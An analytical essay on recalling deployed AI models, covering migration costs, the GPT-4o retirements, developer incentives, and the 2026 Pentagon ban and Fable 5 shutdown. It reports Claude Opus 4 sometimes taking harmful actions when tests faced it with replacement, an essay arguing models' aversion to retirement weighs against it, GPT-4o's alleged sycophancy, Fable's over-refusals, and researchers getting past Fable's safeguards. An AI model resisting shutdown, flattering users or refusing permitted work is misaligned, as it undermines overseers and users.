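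Checking that a product still behaves properly after a model change takes work that lines of code don't measure. For Verint's migration, three assessors marked 146 answers by hand to test how reliable automatic scoring was. Casey and colleagues then used the scoring to compare candidate models with Claude 3 Haiku on accuracy and how often they declined to answer, and separately checked style and speed. Verint chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B for most requests and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for those involving files. Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models and has to replace the models roughly once a year.

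Migration gets quicker with practice. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the first migration at Tursio, another software company, took a couple of months. Tursio reduced this to a couple of weeks by using a set of tests and a standard procedure.

Two weeks fits easily within a six-month notice period but is very long if the developer has to withdraw a dangerous model today. A company that has already tested a fallback can switch sooner, but few of the projects in Kim's study seem to have prepared. Most just replaced one model name with another, and only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work.

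### Who gets the fix: an example with 100 customers

Suppose a hosted model has 100 business customers, 60 using an alias and 40 using a snapshot. The developer finds a fault in the weights and has a corrected version ready on day 1. It points the alias to the new version that day and gives the snapshot customers six months' notice.

The table shows snapshot customers' status on each day if one in five migrates before the deadline, at a steady pace, and the rest fix their software after the shutdown at the rate Kim observed.

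| Day | Alias customers with the fix | Snapshot customers with the fix | Customers still using the faulty version | Customers whose requests fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 90 | 60 | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| 180, after the shutdown | 60 | 8 | 0 | 32 |
| 270 | 60 | 26 | 0 | 14 |

The alias delivers the correction in a day, although some of those 60 products may break because the new version behaves differently. Products on the snapshot avoid that risk, but 36 still have the fault after three months. On day 180, the fault is gone, but 32 products lose service.

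Suppose the developer instead gives the snapshot customers only 60 days' notice, and one in ten migrates in time. Requests from 36 customers then fail at the shutdown, four more than with the longer notice period. But the total time that customers spend on the faulty version falls by about 65%, from roughly 6,500 customer-days to 2,300. If most customers won't act until something breaks, a long notice period mainly prolongs their use of the faulty version.

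Kim recommends longer notice, which is sensible for an ordinary retirement, where the old version does no harm while customers prepare. But when a snapshot has a dangerous fault, the developer can instead put a filter around it on day 1, which covers all 40 customers, or shut it down early. OpenAI promises only as much notice of an early shutdown as is "reasonably possible".

A filter works well against dangerous requests that software can recognise. It helps much less with faults such as bad reasoning or subtle bias, which can affect any answer. With these, the developer has to choose between leaving the snapshot running and breaking the products built on it.

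### The case that switching is easy

Software arguably depends little on a particular model version. Nearly all language models take text and return text, so replacing one can be much easier than replacing a database or an operating system. Routing services let a program reach many models through one interface. Better and cheaper models also appear every few months, so customers have reasons to leave old versions before anyone forces them to.

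Several findings support this. Most of the migrations in Kim's study needed only a few lines of code. Verint's old prompt worked surprisingly well with other models, and rewriting it, whether by hand or automatically, didn't produce a clearly better one. In *Model Deprecation*, the database blogger way0utwest (2026) worries that people may have to rebuild agents and guardrails fitted to one model, but he had no disruption when he moved from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and then 5.5.

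Customers also move to newer models before older ones are retired. When OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest from the API, VentureBeat reported that the model's API usage was already low compared with the GPT-5.1 series. If AI developers mostly retire versions that customers have already left, the late migrations in Kim's data come from a shrinking group. A faulty version might lose most of its users within a year even without a recall.

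The remaining customers leave slowly, however. In Kim's data, users left Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at a nearly constant rate of 23 to 29 migrations a week from February to July 2026, and neither a postponement of the shutdown nor the shutdown itself changed that rate much. Anthropic set firmer deadlines for three Claude models, and the weekly number of fixes rose to 25 times its earlier level, but only in the week after each shutdown.

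Routing services have not solved this problem either. They make it easy to choose another model, but someone still has to notice that the old one is being shut down. Only about 3% of the migrations were in software that already used a router or similar layer. Those projects may have had less code to change than others of similar complexity, but 70% of them still migrated after the shutdown, compared with 72% of projects without such a layer.

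Customers rarely change supplier when a model version is retired. Among migrations that named the new model, 8% moved to a different company and another 16% added a second supplier alongside the first. The share that left was the same whether or not the retirement had broken something. Withdrawing a version is therefore less likely to drive customers away than a developer might fear, at least when it has a replacement ready. If it had to withdraw all its models at once, many of these customers would have no fallback.

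Experience helped only a little. In 85 projects that went through more than one model retirement, the share of late migrations was 73% both the first time and afterwards, although the typical delay fell from 45 days to 22.

Most products need only modest work to switch, and much of the damage comes from not switching in time. Developers can reduce that damage without slowing adoption. Kim suggests putting a warning in the API's responses, where it would reach the running software, because an email may go to a contractor who has left. AWS stops new customers from adopting a version once its notice period begins, so only existing customers have to switch.

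More customers mean more broken products when a developer removes a version. If the example above had 10,000 customers instead of 100, 3,200 of them would have failing requests on day 180. But each customer's migration would be no harder, and the larger market might support better tools for it. Migration is harder for customers who have built more around the version, and building takes time. A model that spreads quickly and turns out to be faulty after a month may have many customers who have built little on it, while one that spread slowly over two years may have fewer customers, but with fine-tuned systems and approvals that depend on it. These studies support the claim that adoption increases the total disruption from a correction, but none compares fast-spreading models with slow ones, so they don't support the claim that speed itself makes each customer harder to move.

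## Users attached to a model, and developers reluctant to withdraw it

A company can adapt its software to a new model, but someone who has confided in the old one every night for a year may not want a replacement. This attachment is another form of the dependence in premise 3. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and brought it back within days because users who were attached to it objected. When OpenAI removed the model again six months later, users protested even more, but the company went ahead.

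### GPT-4o's two removals

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, the longest run of any model after the original one (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as the new default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

Users flooded a Reddit Q&A with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking for GPT-4o back, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news article on the campaign to save the model. The article reports that Altman soon agreed to let Plus subscribers keep choosing GPT-4o, and said OpenAI would watch its usage before deciding how long to keep older models. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* puts the reversal within 24 hours, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o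 and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers got the model back.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. This was a patch, because GPT-4o stayed in service but no longer answered every message sent to it. Some users started a new petition asking OpenAI to stop passing off another model's answers as GPT-4o's.

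On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. It said that it had improved the personality and creative abilities of newer models in response to complaints, that nearly everyone had moved to GPT-5.2, and that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used. It did not give safety as a reason. OpenAI removed the models from ChatGPT on 13 February but kept the API versions available for the time being.

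The campaign has since continued with smaller demands. On 28 February, more than 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. By 11 October, the main petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures. According to 量子位, OpenAI had not responded to the later demands. The last two general-purpose GPT-4o snapshots are due to leave the API on 14 January 2027.

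### What the 0.1% figure counts

In its January notice, OpenAI wrote that "only 0.1% of users" were still choosing GPT-4o each day. That figure covers only people who selected the model in ChatGPT, so it excludes those who used it through the API. Someone who used GPT-4o once a week would count on only about one day in seven.

A petition in February objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months. Anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand, and free users couldn't choose it at all. OpenAI didn't say whether the total behind its 0.1% figure included free users. If it did, and if one user in 20 paid, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o.

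For every 100 million daily users, 0.1% is still 100,000 people. The figure is good evidence that only a small share of users chose GPT-4o on a typical day by January 2026, but it doesn't measure how much those people would lose if it were withdrawn.

### What users said they were losing

The first detailed study of the protest, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), covers the removal in August. It uses 1,482 public English-language posts on X that included the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all the posts and sorted them by what people wrote about the model.

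| What the post expressed | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment to the model, for example as a companion | 402 | 27% |
| Reliance on the model for work or other practical tasks | 192 | 13% |
| Both (also counted in the two rows above) | 93 | 6% |
| None of the study's ten categories | 871 | 59% |

One person described GPT-4o as a partner in their creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. A student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

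The 27% is a share of protest posts, so it doesn't measure how many GPT-4o users were attached to the model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all writing in English on one website over nine days, and people may express more grief or anger in public than they feel. Lai concludes that taking away users' choice was a key catalyst for the protest, but the study's statistical analysis tests only whether posts complaining of lost choice also used the language of rights, which doesn't show that one caused the other.

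Wu studied a longer period, using 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative, and 11% mentioned practical support or a history of working with the model. These percentages are provisional because Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts and had completed only part of the planned accuracy checks.

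In both studies, protesters mentioned attachment more often than practical reliance. Attachment makes a model harder to replace. A business can test whether a new model answers its customers' questions correctly, but a model that scores higher on every test may still disappoint users who miss the old one's manner.

### How attachment forms

People had reacted in similar ways to changes in companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. In 2023, Replika removed its erotic role-play features. Lai describes a case study in which users felt grief and betrayal and treated the change as their companion's death, although the app was still running. When another app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service. Others mourned their companion as dead because they felt it could not exist anywhere else.

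Three days before the February removal of GPT-4o, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were also trying to build their own versions of the model.

Replika and Soulmate were specialist apps, so people can become strongly attached to a product that most of the public never uses. How long people use a product may matter more than how many people use it. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 Replika users, whose relationships with their chatbots mostly formed gradually. Over Kirk and colleagues' four-week experiment, people became sadder about their conversations ending.

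If attachment grows with time, GPT-4o may have been hard to remove partly because it had been the default for 15 months. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, four months after launch, so people had much less time to become attached to it. A model that spreads fast and soon proves faulty might therefore, as with business customers, have many users but few who depend on it deeply. This is an inference, though, and some research on companion apps suggests that deep attachment can form quickly.

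Users can also become attached to a model because of the fault that needs fixing. According to VentureBeat, one critic, Terre, argued that GPT-4o was especially prone to flattering users, mirroring their emotions and reinforcing delusions. Terre saw the campaign to save the model as evidence of the problem. OpenAI had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

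If Terre is right, the people most affected by such a fault will be the most resistant to fixing it. But people had other reasons to value GPT-4o. Some autistic users, for instance, relied on it to sort out their feelings and put them into words. Treating every defence of the model as a symptom would leave users no way to show that it had helped them.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of reactions in different languages, suggests that the window for controlling a model's behaviour closes once attachment to the model becomes widespread. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but his wording fits GPT-4o's later history better, because OpenAI kept control of the model even though control became slower and more difficult.

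### Why users won in August and lost in February

Wu found that posting under #keep4o peaked around the February removal, so protest was no weaker the second time. Other circumstances had changed in the meantime.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Removed on the day GPT-5 launched | 15 days |
| Replacement | GPT-5, which users had not yet tried | GPT-5.2, with a warmer style and more settings for tone |
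| Share of users choosing GPT-4o | Unknown, but it had been the default until that day | 0.1% a day |
| Revenue at stake | Unknown; probably larger | Unknown; probably smaller |
| Result | Restored for paying users within days | Removal went ahead |

OpenAI's account supports the first two rows. The company said it had restored GPT-4o because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move important work, such as generating creative ideas, and preferred the model's style and warmth. By February, OpenAI had given those subscribers another 190 days and had changed its newer models in response to their complaints.

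The revenue row is an inference from the number of users. In August, OpenAI couldn't know how many subscribers would leave over the sudden loss of a model that had been the default the day before. In February, it could roughly estimate from the daily figure how many were likely to care. If it had 100 million daily users, and all 100,000 who chose GPT-4o on a given day paid $20 a month and cancelled, it would lose $2 million a month. Some users posted screenshots of their cancellations, and TechRadar reported renewed anger, but neither shows how many people left.

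Reversing the decision was also easy in August, because OpenAI still had the weights and was still running dated versions of GPT-4o for API customers. By February, keeping the model may have looked riskier. Families had begun suing OpenAI in August 2025, and in November plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions during long conversations. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits when it announced the retirement, so it is only a guess that they influenced the decision.

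The group that won in August may not have been small either. OpenAI called it "a subset" of its paying users and gave no number. Lai's study includes 381 accounts, but it covers only posts in English under one hashtag, and many complaints were on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some complaints came from people whose work had been disrupted, which may have made the backlash harder to dismiss.

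This history partly supports premise 4, since users' objections delayed GPT-4o's removal by about six months but did not prevent it. However, both removals were retirements, and OpenAI did not present either as a fix for a dangerous fault. A developer with evidence of serious harm would have a stronger case for ignoring protests, but it might also have no good replacement ready and no time to make one.

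Users' attachment can also make a model harder to patch. In Wu's study, about 21% of the posts that made a demand opposed changes to GPT-4o's behaviour, such as rerouting or new safety restrictions. But OpenAI kept rerouting sensitive conversations despite the complaints.

### What a developer loses by withdrawing a model

Withdrawing a popular model may reduce the developer's revenue. Wu cites an estimate that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o. This shows that a new model can attract paying customers, but not how many of them would leave if the developer withdrew it.

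A withdrawal can also damage a developer's reputation, particularly if the developer gives no warning. Platformer describes how OpenAI apologized several times and backed down after the GPT-5 launch. A developer that has backed down once may find it harder to refuse the next time, because users have learned that protest can work.

Liability could push a developer to keep a model in service or to withdraw it. Customers who lose the service may claim that the developer broke its contract, and the developer may worry that withdrawing the model will look like an admission that it was defective. But the longer the model stays in service, the more people may have a reason to sue.

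Developers also have reason to hesitate because users may leave for a competitor. One #keep4o post read, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini." If the competitor's model has the same fault, those users are no safer, and the developer that acted responsibly has lost customers. A company might therefore be willing to withdraw a model only if its competitors had to do the same.

However, a harmful model also loses its developer money and trust. OpenAI's quick rollback of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 served its commercial interests too, because the model's flattery was embarrassing. When a fault is obvious and the developer has another version to fall back on, the developer and the public mostly have the same interests.

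A simple calculation shows when they diverge. Suppose a developer makes a monthly profit of $10 from each paying customer, and 5% of all users are paying customers who would cancel if it withdrew a certain model. Withdrawing the model would then cost the developer $0.50 per user per month. Suppose also that the model's fault costs the developer $0.30 per user in expected legal claims and lost trust, and that keeping the model in service costs a fixed $1 million a month.

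With a million users, keeping the model saves $500,000 in profit but costs $1.3 million, so the developer should withdraw it. With ten million users, keeping it saves $5 million and costs $4 million, so the developer profits from keeping it. The savings and costs are equal at five million users. In this example, wide adoption makes the developer less willing to withdraw a faulty model because the fixed cost of keeping it is spread over more people.

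The result changes if the fault costs the developer $0.60 per user in claims and lost trust, which is more than the developer would lose per user by withdrawing the model. Keeping the model then loses money however many users it has, and the loss grows as the model spreads. Adoption increases both the profit at stake and the cost of the harm, so it doesn't always favour keeping the model.

The decision therefore depends largely on how much of the harm the developer pays for. If the fault does $1.20 of damage per user and the developer pays a quarter of that, its cost is $0.30 per user, as in the first case. With ten million users, it would keep the model even though the total damage far exceeded the profit. This is especially likely when harms are slow, because people who never trace a harm to a chatbot won't sue over it. Revenue also arrives every month, whereas families first sued OpenAI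 about 15 months after GPT-4o's launch.

### Objections on the models' behalf

Some people object to retirement because of what it might mean for the model. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (2026), an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Fiora Starlight argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement. She considers retiring them disrespectful and thinks the practice could make future AI less aligned, meaning less likely to act as people intend. The founders of Anima Labs did not review the essay before she published it.

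*On Deprecations* (Tessera and Janus, 2025) calls retiring a model at least partly irreversible and says that developers should avoid it while so much about these models is uncertain. Arrow and Fisher used similar reasoning about wild land, but here the irreversible step is withdrawing the model, so the argument favours leaving it in service.

The main evidence that models are averse to retirement is what they write when people ask them about it. Training and the wording of the question both shape those answers. Fiora Starlight reports that newer models show much less aversion, but suspects that these models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developers. On that reading, both a model's objections and its lack of objections count against retirement, so asking models can't settle the question.

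Developers have a practical reason to consider how models respond to being retired, even if models have no experiences. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes fictional tests in which Claude Opus 4 faced being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but sometimes took harmful actions when the test left it no other option. Anthropic hopes to reduce this risk partly through training and partly by retiring models in ways they are less likely to find concerning.

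Anthropic now interviews models when it retires them and records any preferences they express, without promising to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were generally neutral about its retirement but included a request for more support for users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic then published guidance for people moving from one model to another. This guidance might make a withdrawal easier for users, whether or not the model has interests of its own.

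The case for sparing a model is weaker when it is causing serious harm, because the harm to people may be well documented while the possible loss to the model is very uncertain. A developer can also stop running a model without destroying it.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models, and of models it uses heavily internally, for as long as the company exists. Storing weights is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running a model for the public costs far more, and Anthropic says the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers.

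A developer that has saved an older model can roll back to it if that model doesn't share the fault and the developer still has enough computing capacity and software that can run it. If the developer has kept only the weights, restoring the model may take days or weeks, which could be too slow in an emergency.

Keeping an old model in limited service avoids some of that delay. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app, and to API customers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company chose this model partly because many users and researchers were fond of it. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models. Limited access may soften users' opposition to a retirement, but it would not suit a model with a dangerous fault.

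Preserving a model's weights also reduces the harm of withdrawing it by mistake. A developer that is unsure whether a fault is serious can take the model offline, investigate, and restore it if the concern proves unfounded. Even then, users may have left or spent weeks without help they relied on. The developer also has to protect the stored weights from theft, especially if it withdrew the model because of a dangerous ability.

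If OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, as the GPT-4o coalition wants, it could no longer recall the model. The coalition argues that publication would be safe because OpenAI's 2024 assessment rated GPT-4o as low-risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously. Those ratings don't cover the emotional manipulation alleged in the lawsuits. In ChatGPT, OpenAI sent sensitive conversations to a safer model, but it could not do that on other people's copies, even if the allegations proved true.

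## Two forced withdrawals of Claude in 2026

GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT mainly affected individuals. In 2026, the US government twice forced organisations to stop using Claude, and these cases better show how a withdrawal affects organisations. The Pentagon ordered its staff and contractors to remove all of Anthropic's products over six months. A few months later, an export-control order led Anthropic to shut off two new models for everyone in one evening.

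### The Pentagon orders Claude out

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human control. When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, as Vincent (2026) explains in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*.

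Hegseth announced the ban on 27 February and gave the department six months to carry it out. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors had to stop using them on defence work by the same date. The order included systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that Davies could allow longer use "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for critical work with no viable alternative.

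In the same memo, Davies warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter" if an adversary exploited weaknesses in the products. But the military kept using Claude in its war with Iran. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that soldiers should not lose important tools during major combat, according to Fortune (2026).

Officials accepted six months of catastrophic risk, so either they did not think the danger was urgent or they thought that removing Claude suddenly would be worse. Seventeen former national security officials later argued in a legal brief that the label was a pretext for punishing Anthropic, which would support the first explanation.

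The deadline also slipped. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and Davies's 180 days on 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that Davies issued a nearly identical memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The new memo omitted the earlier description of Anthropic as an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

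### What the Pentagon had to rebuild

Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's hurdles for classified networks in late 2024, and in March 2026 it was still the only one with models there. Claude's main job was to sift and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports. It worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and could not fire weapons, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the magazine behind Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

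Replacing the model itself is quick. A source close to Palantir, the defence technology company that hosts Claude inside secure military networks, said it was "simple to swap out the models". Changing everything that people have built around the model takes longer.

Reuters described much of this in a March report carried by Air Force Times. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and choose targets, contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. Palantir would have to connect Maven to another model and rebuild parts of the software. Pentagon developers had also made agents to search large amounts of data, and expected to lose them in the switch.

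Any replacement then needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

Staff habits were harder to transfer. People who had used Claude for months knew which prompts it handled badly and which answers to check twice. Lauren Kahn worried that they would keep watching for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. This safety risk of withdrawal would not show up in a count of broken software, and it mostly affects the people who had learned the old model best.

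Contractors had to find Claude before they could remove it. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application it bought sends requests to Anthropic. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to find and report every use by 1 August, and Breaking Defense noted that even compiling an accurate inventory could be difficult. By contrast, a developer that shuts down its own servers can cut off every user without knowing who they are, and hidden uses are discovered when they fail.

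### Resistance inside the department

Many of the people who had to carry out the order disagreed with it. One IT contractor told Reuters that the department's career IT staff "hate this move because they had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor considered Claude the best model available and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

Some staff complied slowly because they were still using Claude to create workflows. Others kept the option of going back to Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Staff who did stop using Claude sometimes had no equivalent tool, and one official said people were now querying large datasets by hand in Excel.

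The delay therefore had two causes. People depended on Claude and wanted to keep it, as we would expect from premise 3. They also doubted that the ban would last, and did not want to spend months rebuilding a system only to reverse the work. Court rulings prolonged that doubt. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in the summer, and then an appeals court in Washington upheld the ban by two votes to one in September. Such doubt would probably cause less resistance to a recall over a fault that everyone accepted.

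### How the forecasts compared with the outcome

People involved in replacing Claude expected it to take a long time. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in March that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) quotes the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying it would take more than a month even to begin moving the tools used in Iran. In early June, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

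Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September. He said that Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of September, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In early October, the department said it had stopped using Claude. The BBC's sources contradicted the official account of when Maven had moved.

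If the official account is broadly right, the whole replacement took about seven months, much less than Saunders estimated for certification alone. Saunders was describing a typical replacement, but the Pentagon has a lot of control over its own approvals and could presumably speed them up when its leaders wanted to. Ordinary companies have less room to do this, particularly if an outside regulator has to approve the change.

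Michael's 90% was also a rough spoken estimate, and the systems left until last may have been the hardest to move. He had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a reason to make the migration sound easy. He said that the switch had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that they found Grok far faster than both. He may be right, since models improved a good deal between March and September, but users in his own department had given Reuters a very different account in the spring.

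Paperwork took up much of the seven months. The Air Force issued its own order, which was less than a page long, on 21 May, 49 days after Davies's second memo. The Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to contractors is dated 9 July, when 98 of the 180 days had passed, although some contractors seem to have heard earlier. The notice gave contractors 54 days to remove Claude. The phase-out was long partly because orders move slowly through a very large organisation, so its length would overstate the technical difficulty of leaving Claude.

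The ban also cost Anthropic more than its military sales. The company had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, but it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic made that claim while suing the government, so it had reason to estimate high. But some military contractors did begin cutting ties with the company within days of the announcement.

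### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations to use in defending software against attack. Both models were offline by the end of Friday.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic considered this a minor flaw. It says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

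Others took the safeguards' failures more seriously. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said on launch day that it had broken through Fable's safeguards within a few hours and made further progress over two more days. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of a White House council of technology advisers, said officials had first asked Amodei to patch or withdraw Fable, and Amodei had declined.

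According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern Time on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote on his blog that he could still use Fable at 9:01pm. Shortly after midnight, Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the company had turned both models off late on the evening of 12 June. The withdrawal therefore took less than seven hours, and Anthropic may have spent much of that time deciding how to comply.

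Anthropic objected to the order, criticising "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw. That many people are unlikely to have come to rely on Fable in three days, so the number probably refers to everyone who had access. Still, the objection shows that within days of a model's release, a developer can cite its reach as a reason to keep it in service.

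### Export controls as a way to withdraw a model

Governments designed export controls to restrict who may receive a product, not to recall one. The June order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models, wherever they were. It did not require Anthropic to shut anything down.

The law firm Steptoe explains how this rule led to a complete shutdown. A company needs a federal licence to provide an export-controlled product to a foreigner abroad. The law also treats giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, and the order took effect immediately, so the company cut off Americans as well.

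Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by another law firm, describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. It also explains that customers could not simply have locked out their foreign staff, because software can send requests to a model without anyone logging in. A company would have had to know the nationality of every person whose work reached Fable through an internal tool or an automated agent.

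This recall method was very fast but crude. The order at first made no exception for organisations using Mythos 5 to protect software, although cutting them off could probably do the public the most harm. On 26 June, two weeks later, the government approved restoring access for some of the American ones. O'Brien and colleagues had suggested approving safety-critical customers in advance, but nobody had done so, so the government and Anthropic had to work out a list while the models were off.

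The method also depends on the company hosting the model. Jeremy Kahn's article quotes a cybersecurity researcher who points out that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as encryption in the 1990s, generally failed. Encryption software could spread as copies, but Fable's users had none, so one company could comply for all of them.

If AI companies start checking nationality, they could obey a future order by cutting off only foreigners, and Americans would keep using a model the government considered dangerous. That might make sense if the worry is foreign attackers, but it would be a poor response to a model that gives everybody bad medical advice.

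### What customers lost and what they could still use

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable of those still on general sale. Opus 4.8 already handled requests to Fable that the safeguards blocked, so Anthropic had a fallback in place before the full shutdown.

One company's account suggests that this worked well for routine tasks. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) reports that agents on the company's content platform had switched automatically to Opus 4.8. When Fable returned, Cosmic left those agents on Opus 4.8 unless a customer chose to switch back, and recommended the older model as the default for most work. For these users, the newest model was useful but not essential. Cosmic was also advertising its ability to survive such disruptions, so it had an interest in presenting the episode as manageable.

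The British MP Tom Tugendhat described much more serious harm, complaining that dozens of British hospitals and companies doing vital research had lost access overnight. Fable had been out for only three days, so most of them probably lost a promising new tool and went back to the one they had used the week before. The damage would have been worse for anyone who had already moved an important project to Fable because no other model could do it.

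Switching to Opus 4.8 also took some companies more work than it took Cosmic. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to search their software for anything that called Fable or Mythos, including aliases and automatic routing. It also advised them to check, before sending the work to another model, whether their contracts, data rules, testing procedures or regulators required a review. A company whose software always switched to the latest model could have faced this work without deciding to use Fable.

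### What changed when the models returned

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable on its own platforms the next day, after a 19-day outage. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services waited a little longer.

Fable returned with a patch, a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable's safeguards to reject many harmless requests as a safety margin, and the new classifier widened that margin.

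*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that the model had become worse, with basic biology questions blocked and coding more restricted. Independent testers also had trouble with the safeguards. In one test of long tasks, Fable refused about 35% of them and sometimes handed over to Opus 4.8 partway through, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. The June patch can't explain all of these refusals, because the original safeguards were also strict.

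Subscribers could also use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable, and would soon have to pay for each use. The switch to paid use was initially due on 8 July (Android Authority, 2026), but Anthropic later extended subscribers' access to 12 July. This was a commercial decision and did not correct a fault, but for customers it was another difference between the restored model and the one that had been withdrawn.

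The order of events matters for premise 4. Sacks's account implies that Anthropic could have avoided the shutdown by patching Fable when officials first asked. Anthropic produced a patch within 18 days of the shutdown, which had given it a strong reason to accept extra false alarms that it had apparently thought unnecessary. If the model had still been earning money, the company might have taken longer or refused to accept them.

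### Comparing the two withdrawals

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the order | More than a year on classified networks | Three days |
| Notice | Six months, which became seven | None |
| Depth of integration | Workflows, agents, security approvals and staff habits | Probably shallow for most customers |
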